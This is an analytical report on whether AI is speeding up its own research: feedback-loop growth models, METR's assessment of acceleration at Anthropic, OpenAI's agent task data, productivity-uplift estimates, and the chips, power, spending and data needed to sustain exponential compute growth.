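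A minimum generation time also allows exponential growth without r being exactly 1. In a sequence Ord thinks is plausible, progress starts as an exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth becomes superexponential. Once they can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, provided each generation still multiplies capability by a fixed factor. Finally it levels off. But if ideas get harder to find and nothing makes up for it, the factor won't stay fixed, and each generation will bring a smaller gain than the last.

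Ord's result is stronger evidence against the most extreme forecasts than against rapid change. He points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into each year, even if the curve kept its original shape.

### Tasks that resist automation

The standard model also assumes that AI does all of the research. If people still have to do some of it, Amdahl's law applies, as it did to parallel training. When AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes ten times faster. Better AI then brings no further speed-up, which breaks the feedback loop.

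The share of work left to humans can shrink as AI improves, though. If it falls from 10% to 5% and then 2.5%, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to 20 and then 40. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. That result includes feedback through other kinds of research and the economy, so it doesn't show that automating software research alone would be enough.

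AI may also speed up some parts of software research and leave others almost unchanged. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one. The total compute can't fall by more than half, however efficient that process becomes. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which the loop is strong at first but weakens as the other process comes to use nearly all the compute.

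They expect the largest gains where a computer can easily check the result, such as whether a program runs faster. A design for a new kind of model is harder to check. The loop might therefore speed up progress in a narrow set of skills, such as optimising code, without doing the same for the wider abilities most jobs need. Progress in the narrow skills could still spread, for instance if an AI system found an algorithm that lets models learn from much less data.

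### Ceilings

Physics limits how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do, and r falls to zero when they reach that limit. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* therefore treats accelerating growth as always being one part of an S-shaped curve. Some limits are close. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that already runs at 50% of the possible efficiency, so it can improve only twofold.

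For software as a whole, Eth and Davidson see no reason for the ceiling to lie just above human ability. They expect the first systems able to automate AI research to use far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests a lot of room for improvement. Ord is less sure that progress would get that far, since neural networks or the available training data may impose lower limits than physics does.

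A ceiling limits the total gain but may do little to slow the early stages. If the ceiling were somewhat more than a thousand times the starting level, the loop with r = 1.3 and β = 1 would complete its first ten doublings in less than five times the time taken by the first, provided r stayed constant over that period. The distance to the ceiling therefore matters a great deal, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

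### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", though they seem to be getting stronger. They test this by multiplying three quantities: the returns to research, the ECI points gained from better software, and the additional research effort gained from each ECI point. The loop accelerates progress if the product is above 1.

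They set the returns to research at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They also estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.065 points on the ECI. For the loop to sustain itself, that 0.065-point gain has to increase research effort by 1%, or about 15% per point.

Nobody has measured how much productivity rises per point, so they make a rough estimate. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Its 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with AI. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is an increase of 9% per point. A 1% gain in efficiency would then produce just under 0.6% more research effort, so the loop would have to be about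 1.7 times stronger to sustain itself.

Naam estimates that AI self-improvement falls short by a factor of 5 to 10 of what it would need "to sustain itself, let alone run away". He expects AI to start improving itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. He also warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

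The gap between 1.7 and 5–10 is smaller than it looks, because the result depends heavily on the assumed productivity gain. Cunningham and colleagues call the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and add that research effort rises by less than researchers' productivity because experiments also need compute. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With those figures, the same calculation gives 2% to 4% per point, so the loop would have to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam's range of 5–10 corresponds to a productivity gain of about 1.3 to 1.6 times.

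The calculation could also be wrong in the other direction, because an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return on each point is probably increasing. As an example, they say the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

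The result also depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold growth a year, but also list an estimate of tenfold. With tenfold growth and everything else unchanged, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7% per point, so the loop would already be self-sustaining. But the same rise in the ECI would then probably have taken much more effective compute, so each gain in efficiency would be worth fewer points. Allowing for this raises the threshold to about 11% if training compute grows four- to fivefold a year.

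Research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing ninefold a year while efficiency still triples, the returns to research are only 0.5, and the threshold doubles to about 31%. They leave this increase out because they don't know how much of total research spending it represents. They also leave out revenue from better AI, which can buy more chips and would strengthen the loop.

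All of these inputs predate METR's November 2026 update. The threefold figure for algorithmic progress comes from a 2024 study, the fourfold productivity gain from April 2026, and the research results in Naam's post from July or earlier. The estimates therefore describe the loop as it was before the latest models. Cunningham and Whitfill, writing for METR (2026), call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most useful new evidence would be a randomised trial of how much more research people complete when given a slightly better model.

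## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is probably already speeding up research at Anthropic. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and attributes most of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

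### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists the data METR saw, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

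The central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate includes some models the public has never used. The Indian Express reports that three of these, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October.

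METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it can't publish. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though some disagreement remained. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up, but calls that number very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, that guess implies that without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

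Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

### How firm is the factor of two?

METR's estimates of the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the scores, and came to only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

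Released models alone don't show a clear change of pace. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at them could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate. Anthropic's trend line for its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above that line, while the later Claude Opus 4.7 is only about one point above it. But Opus 4.7 is weaker than Mythos Preview, so it can't show that Anthropic's best models returned to the old pace.

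A single jump can look like a faster trend. Suppose progress continued at 13.6 points a year, apart from one extra jump of 5.8 points halfway through the year. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year would rise by 22.3 points, or 1.6 times the old rate. Anthropic's estimate in the technical report for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR's figure is higher because it added newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks those models rule out the single-jump explanation.

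Another limitation is that the AECI covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns the acceleration may not extend to messier tasks. METR adds that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. But the estimate could also be too low, because METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further and evidence that the AECI has at times understated growth in real-world impact.

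The redactions are a bigger obstacle for outsiders than any of these statistical doubts, because Anthropic removed material that included METR's reasons for crediting AI. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

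### What Anthropic had said before

Anthropic's public risk report for August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

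Statistically, 1.97 and 2 are the same number. The difference matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing risk as models improve, has a threshold at two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out its two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
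2. This is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks, based on METR's report, that Anthropic has already crossed it.

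Anthropic's model reports are also weaker evidence against an acceleration than they seem. According to Mowshowitz, the September report for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. That figure and the later 1.7 both fall short of a sustained doubling but lie within METR's interval.

### OpenAI's agents and researchers

OpenAI has published more about what its agents do than about how fast its models improve. In September, it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also warned that overall progress would probably rise more slowly than its measures of activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

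A second report, OpenAI's *The jagged frontier* from 18 November, is the source of the agents' success rates discussed earlier, which at least doubled between March and October on tasks of two to eight hours. The title refers to how unevenly the agents performed across types of work.

| Work given to OpenAI's agents | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
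| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run models | 25% |

These differences make the overall rise hard to interpret, since researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the delegated work to two-fifths, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Conversely, if researchers trust a better model with harder tasks, the overall success rate will understate its improvement.

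Use of the agents has grown quickly. By October, the typical researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day at OpenAI's list prices, up from $1,500 in September. Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, eleven times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). But eight hours of agent work may not be worth as much as eight hours of a person's work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that more research activity doesn't by itself show that science is progressing faster, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct.

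OpenAI also asked who had the main ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers in pre-training credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named, Infobae reports.

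None of this has visibly doubled the rate at which OpenAI's results improve. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives 16.4 points a year for the company's internal version of the ECI, only about 17% above Epoch AI's figure of 14. That fits a modest speed-up better than a doubling, but it doesn't rule out an acceleration at OpenAI, because it doesn't compare the company with its own earlier pace.

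### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra estimates that AI would have to speed up their work by a factor of about ten.

**Software is only part of progress.** Cotra treats capability as effective compute, which grows through both training compute and better methods. If training compute grows at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the acceleration. Suppose compute and methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total from two units to four then requires three from methods, triple their old contribution. If methods used to contribute twice as much as compute, they have to speed up only 2.5 times. Cotra estimates a speedup of 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share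 of it are uncertain.

**Researchers are only part of research.** They also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that

research effort = √(labour × experimental compute).

If experimental compute stays on its old trend, doubling research effort takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, so the uplift has to be between 4 and 9.

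**Faster research uses up easy ideas sooner.** Before the speedup, growth in staff and compute made up for the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Faster research makes that difficulty increase faster, but the number of human researchers still grows at about the old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the required uplift would be about ten after several months.

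She explains that an uplift of ten is roughly like each researcher living through ten days for every day in the outside world. Giving every researcher nine colleagues would usually achieve less, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The logic is sound, but the result depends heavily on the second assumption. If labour's share of research effort is s, the required uplift equals the acceleration in methods raised to the power 1/s.

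| Labour's share of research effort | Methods improve twice as fast | Methods improve three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 50% (Cotra's assumption) | 4 | 9 |
| 33% | 8 | 27 |

All of these figures also leave out any gains from AI making the experiments themselves more productive. If AI helps researchers run tests with less compute or abandon bad ones early, they can reach the same pace with a smaller uplift.

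The third step could matter even more than Cotra's rounding suggests. The growth model from the previous section can be run with r = 1, no duplicated work, equal shares for labour and experiments, and methods that used to improve threefold a year. Sustaining twice that pace then requires an uplift of 4 at the start, 12 after six months and 36 after a year. With r = 2, the figures are 4, 7 and 12. Nobody at Anthropic reports an uplift anywhere near 36. If AI had caused the whole year's acceleration, ideas would have to be easier to find than r = 1 implies, or experiments less of a constraint than Cotra assumes. If other causes mattered in late 2025, as METR believes, the numbers are easier to reconcile, because AI had to sustain the faster pace for less than a year.

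### What staff report and what researchers measure

Cotra finds it striking that Anthropic's staff report almost the same uplift. In informal Slack polls in October, those who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to the Indian Express.

The agreement adds little support to her estimate. Infobae reports that METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because a more productive individual doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Respondents may also be answering only for the work that AI helps with. If AI makes half of a job 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast.

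People can be wrong about whether AI helps them. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, software developers felt that AI had made them faster, but they took 19% longer with it. On LessWrong, wunan cited this trial as a reason to disbelieve an earlier Anthropic survey in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. In May 2026, METR found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, and criticised the survey's sample size and question framing.

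The trial tested tools now far out of date, so it can't show how much today's models help. Later work by METR and its staff points to a real gain, though mostly a smaller one than the polls suggest. Technical workers in the METR survey described in the previous section reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Kwa (2026) instead estimated the gain from code output at Anthropic, where contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive, assuming that a line of code is as useful now as it was then. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. For instance, the calculation overstates the gain if agents write longer code for the same job.

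In OpenAI's staff survey, 101 people said what they would give up for three months to keep their access to leading programming agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its compute. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, another rough estimate is that agents multiply the value of the team's labour by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The question was hypothetical and the answers were probably quick guesses too, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents make everyone ten times as productive.

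| Evidence | Uplift |
|---|---|
| METR's 2025 trial of software developers | 0.8 |
| METR's survey of technical workers | 1.4–2 |
| OpenAI's staff survey, as calculated above | about 1.7 |
| Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code output | more than 2 |
| Anthropic staff with Claude Mythos 5 | about 6 |
| Cotra's estimate for October 2026 | about 10 |
| Anthropic staff with the best internal model, October 2026 | about 12 |

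The figures cover different people, tools and dates, so they don't have to agree. The two highest may be right for Anthropic's newest models, which no outsider has been able to test. But only Cotra's figure is connected to a measured change in the pace of progress, and that connection depends on the assumptions above.

### A rate that doubled once and a rate that keeps rising

METR's data show that the average rate over the past year was higher than before, but not that the rate is still rising. A single increase and a continuing one can look identical after one year, but they have very different consequences. The table compares a constant rate of 14 AECI points a year with one that doubles once and one that doubles at the start of every year.

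| Total gain in AECI points | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rate | 14 | 28 | 42 |
| Rate doubles once | 28 | 56 | 84 |
| Rate doubles every year | 28 | 84 | 196 |

If the rate doubles once and then holds steady, the time horizon still grows exponentially. At five points per doubling, the horizon would double about every two months instead of every four. Growth is superexponential only if the rate keeps rising.

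A self-improvement loop can produce either pattern. Suppose people's work alone would improve the software by one unit in a given period, and every improvement lets AI add another half as large. The total improvement is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. The loop doubles the pace, which then stays at that level as long as the outside inputs keep growing as before. If each improvement brought another two-thirds as large, the pace would triple. The sum has no limit only if each gain brings another at least as large. A doubled rate therefore fits a real feedback loop that is still too weak to sustain itself.

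There are some hints that the rate is still rising. One is METR's remark about recent growth rates. Another is that the published estimates for Anthropic rose from at least 1.5 in September to 1.7 and then 1.9 as newer models were included. But these estimates cover overlapping periods, and all three fit within METR's interval. Comparing the first and second halves of the year wouldn't show whether the rate is rising either, because with half as many models spread over half as much time, each slope would be nearly three times as uncertain.

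### Extrapolating the acceleration

Cotra makes the simplest case for further acceleration, arguing that better models will automate more research, which will speed up researchers further and produce better models sooner. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz also thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude would start leading the company's research in mid-2027.

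Recent forecasting errors are a reason to take seriously the possibility that AI is already speeding up its own development. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

In Cotra's model, each doubling of the pace also requires a much larger uplift than the last, which is a strong reason for caution. In the earlier example, where compute and methods each originally contributed one unit a year, doubling the total pace meant raising the contribution of methods from one to three. That takes an uplift of nine when labour and experiments matter equally. To double the pace again, methods would have to contribute seven units, which takes an uplift of 49, even before ideas get harder to find. Anthropic could reach 49 within about a year if uplift doubles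 every few months, as the polls suggest, but it could take far longer if those polls mostly reflect enthusiasm.

Even taken at face value, the polls don't imply a loop strong enough to run away. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at about 15% more research effort per ECI point. Suppose Anthropic gained nine AECI points, about four months of progress at the faster rate, while the uplift its staff reported doubled from 6 to 12. That is 8% more productivity per point, slightly over half the threshold. Research effort would have risen by less, because experiments also need compute. This is a very rough calculation from weak data, but the result is close to the half-strength loop that would double the pace of software improvement and then hold it there.

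Further acceleration also depends on AI taking over work that people still do. OpenAI's researchers think they are still better than agents at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of results. One of them had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long. If people keep it, their speed will increasingly limit the pace of research, however fast agents run experiments.

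METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It considers this a serious reason to think progress could accelerate again. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view.

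## What hardware, power and data would sustained exponential gains need?

METR's outlook on bottlenecks covers only twelve months, and exponential growth would need far more hardware and power after that. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training run of 2030 will need about 35 gigawatts (GW) of computing equipment. That is more than twice the combined capacity of the 99 large AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks. Sites already under construction could sustain the trend until about 2028, but companies haven't announced anything close to the capacity needed for 2030.

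### Where the growth in training compute comes from

The compute used in a training run equals the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the length of the run, and the utilisation (the share of peak speed the chips reach in practice). Epoch AI estimated how fast each factor has grown for leading models since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | Range | Room for more |
|---|---|---|---|
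| More chips | 1.69x | 1.5–1.91x | Large, if money, power and factories keep up |
| Longer runs | 1.53x | 1.37–1.71x | Nearly used up |
| Faster chips | 1.41x | 1.36–1.48x | Continuing |
| Higher utilisation | about 1.1x | 1.0–1.2x | Small |

Multiplied together, these come to about fourfold growth a year. The fivefold estimate starts in 2020 and covers only language models.

Utilisation can't exceed 100%. If a training run now reaches 40% of peak speed, perfect utilisation would give a one-time 2.5-fold increase in its compute, equal to about seven months of fivefold annual growth. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, argues that utilisation in large training runs has barely changed.

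Run length has a less obvious limit. A developer who starts later gets better chips and better methods, so a very long run wastes time on old ones. Suppose computing per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year and methods improve threefold, which makes 4.05-fold together. A run of L years that has to finish on a fixed date then achieves effective compute proportional to

L × 4.05^(−L).

This is highest when L is 1/ln 4.05 years, or 8.6 months. A twelve-month run would achieve slightly less than a six-month one. Epoch AI expects leading runs to reach the best length around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. If AI doubled the pace of improvement in methods, from threefold to ninefold a year, the best length would fall to 4.8 months.

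Epoch AI estimates that training runs for language models have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would drop to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

### Can factories supply the chips?

The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Leading developers' computing power has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. OpenAI still used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even without competition for chips, it could keep outgrowing the market at that pace for only four or five years before it needed every AI chip in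 the world.

An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging that joins them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of such memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor production. AI companies can therefore get more processors made by outbidding phone makers for production capacity, but more memory and packaging require new factories.

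Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and it is still tight. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives industry estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that packages most AI chips, has capacity for over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. If TSMC meets the target and each wafer still holds as many chips, the number of chips could double. With chips 1.41 times as fast, total computing power could grow about threefold. The research firm DIGITIMES forecasts average demand of 180,000 wafers a month in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*, so the target isn't far-fetched.

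Memory may be harder to expand cheaply. Its share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI. More complex chips also take longer to test. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's new Rubin chips could take up to seven times as long to test as its Hopper chips.

### An extrapolation to 2030

The largest known training run is Grok 4's, from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers may have trained larger models since without disclosing the compute. If the record grows fivefold a year, it will reach about 6 × 10^28 FLOP by mid-2028. Epoch AI's range of fourfold to sixfold a year gives 3 × 10^28 to 1.1 × 10^29 FLOP.

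Converting this into hardware assumes that each run lasts nine months at 40% utilisation. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, which Epoch AI puts at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The power estimate is based on Colossus 2, an AI data centre in Memphis that uses about 845 watts per H100-equivalent.

That figure should fall as chips improve. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months, while their power use and hardware cost doubled every year. Performance per watt therefore rose about 26% a year, and cost per watt stayed roughly constant. The last column uses about $32 billion per GW, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $35 billion for a 1.1 GW site.

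| Largest run, mid-year | Training compute (FLOP) | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost of the site or sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 0.7 million | 0.6 GW | $18 billion |
| 2028 | 6 × 10^28 | 3.3 million | 2.2 GW | $71 billion |
| 2029 | 3 × 10^29 | 17 million | 9 GW | $280 billion |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10^30 | 83 million | 35 GW | $1.1 trillion |

These are rough figures. Training with 16-bit numbers would double the hardware needed. OpenAI's data suggest that computing per watt has improved faster, by about 1.34-fold a year, which would lower the 2030 figure to 29 GW. A developer can reuse the hardware after the run, so the run accounts for only part of the hardware's cost.

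Existing hardware could meet the requirement for 2027. Colossus 2 has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and could perform about 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP in nine months. The trend wouldn't require that much until around the start of 2028. Capacity exceeds the trend because companies normally use most of their chips for work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, and that in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments. A company can give a larger share to one run, but this leaves fewer chips for customers, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes demand for AI output as growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

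If the trend continues, the 2028 run would need almost all the power of the largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin. That site should reach 2,263 megawatts (MW) in the second quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The 2029 run would need four sites of that size, and the 2030 run more than fifteen. Developers could spread a run over several sites, but it would be somewhat less efficient.

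Colossus 2, the largest site, had an estimated 946 MW in September. If the capacity of the largest site doubled every year, it would reach about 15 GW in four years. By 30 November Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which would give 20 GW at the same growth rate. The record has doubled faster than that, every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace it would reach 35 GW.

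Current plans fall short of both rates. Even yearly doubling would require a 3.5 GW site by mid-2028, compared with the 2.3 GW planned for Fairwater Wisconsin. But Epoch AI's list of planned sites is incomplete because it includes only those where construction has begun. Sites take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach 1 GW after construction starts, so a fast builder could still add one by mid-2028, and current plans are a poor guide to 2030.

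The grid would have to grow too. Cooling and other equipment add 20% to 50% to a data centre's power needs, so 35 GW of computing equipment requires 42 to 53 GW of supply, about four to five times New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. Spreading the run over many sites would avoid drawing all of this power from one local grid, but it would still require new power stations.

The 2030 run would need 83 million H100-equivalents, about four times all the AI computing power sold through 2025. If the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, though, the run would need only about a tenth of it. The growth of the whole industry therefore matters more than the size of any single run.

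### How long can spending keep growing?

Money is the most important limit on that growth. If computing power per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, spending on chips must grow about 1.85-fold a year for the total computing power sold to grow 2.5-fold.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend about $725 billion on all capital projects in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans, according to Fortune and SiliconANGLE. The sites for the table's 2030 run would cost one and a half times the original $725 billion.

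This spending is already straining the companies' cash flow. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. They can borrow the difference for a while. In its case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. Anthropic's compute spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

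The size of the economy is a firmer limit. American investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. If it grew 1.85-fold a year while the rest of the economy barely grew, it would reach about 5% in early 2028 and 16% in early 2030. Investors might accept 5% if AI revenue kept rising. An economy could afford 16% only if AI had already made it much more productive, or if households and other industries spent much less.

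### What would happen if spending levelled off?

Computing per dollar improves much more slowly than training compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that it improves 1.35-fold a year, with a range of 1.25 to 1.47, while Genewein and colleagues use 1.5-fold, based on six decades of hardware progress. A company can simply decide to double its budget, but to improve computing per dollar, engineers have to fit more computation into each chip. Each new manufacturing process contributes only part of the improvement. TSMC's next process, A14, should increase circuit density by almost 20% and run 10% to 15% faster at the same power, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). The rest has to come from better chip designs, less precise arithmetic and larger packages. Higher prices cancel some of the gain. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC may charge 5%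 to 10% more for advanced wafers in 2027, and up to 20% more for packaging.

The historical relation between effective compute and the ECI gives a rough idea of what would follow, assuming 3.7 ECI points per doubling of effective compute and five per doubling of the time horizon.

| Scenario | Effective compute, growth per year | ECI points per year | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
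| Recent trend | 15x | 14.5 | 4 months |
| Flat spending, methods still improve threefold | 4x | 7.5 | 8 months |
| Flat spending, methods slow down too | 1.6x | 2.4 | 25 months |
| Only computing per dollar improves | 1.35x | 1.6 | 37 months |

The third scenario uses the growth model from the discussion of self-improvement, with returns to research of 1 and equal weight given to labour and experimental compute. If the number of researchers and their productivity stay constant while experimental compute grows 1.35-fold a year, research effort grows 1.16-fold a year, and methods eventually improve at the same rate. AI that made researchers more productive every year would move this scenario closer to the second.

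The time horizon still grows exponentially in every scenario. "The exponential continues" could therefore be true even if the horizon doubled only every three years, though progress would feel much slower than in 2026.

The slowdown would also come late, since a developer could keep expanding its training runs for several years after its spending stopped rising. Suppose chips last five years and spending has doubled every year. The fleet of chips in use then cost about 1.9 times the latest year's budget. If the budget stops growing, the fleet keeps growing until it holds five equal years of purchases, which makes it 2.6 times as large even if the chips don't improve.

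### Is there enough training data?

Training compute is useful only if there is something to train on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token. With 20 tokens per parameter, as in Chinchilla, a run with compute C needs D tokens, where

C ≈ 0.3 × D².

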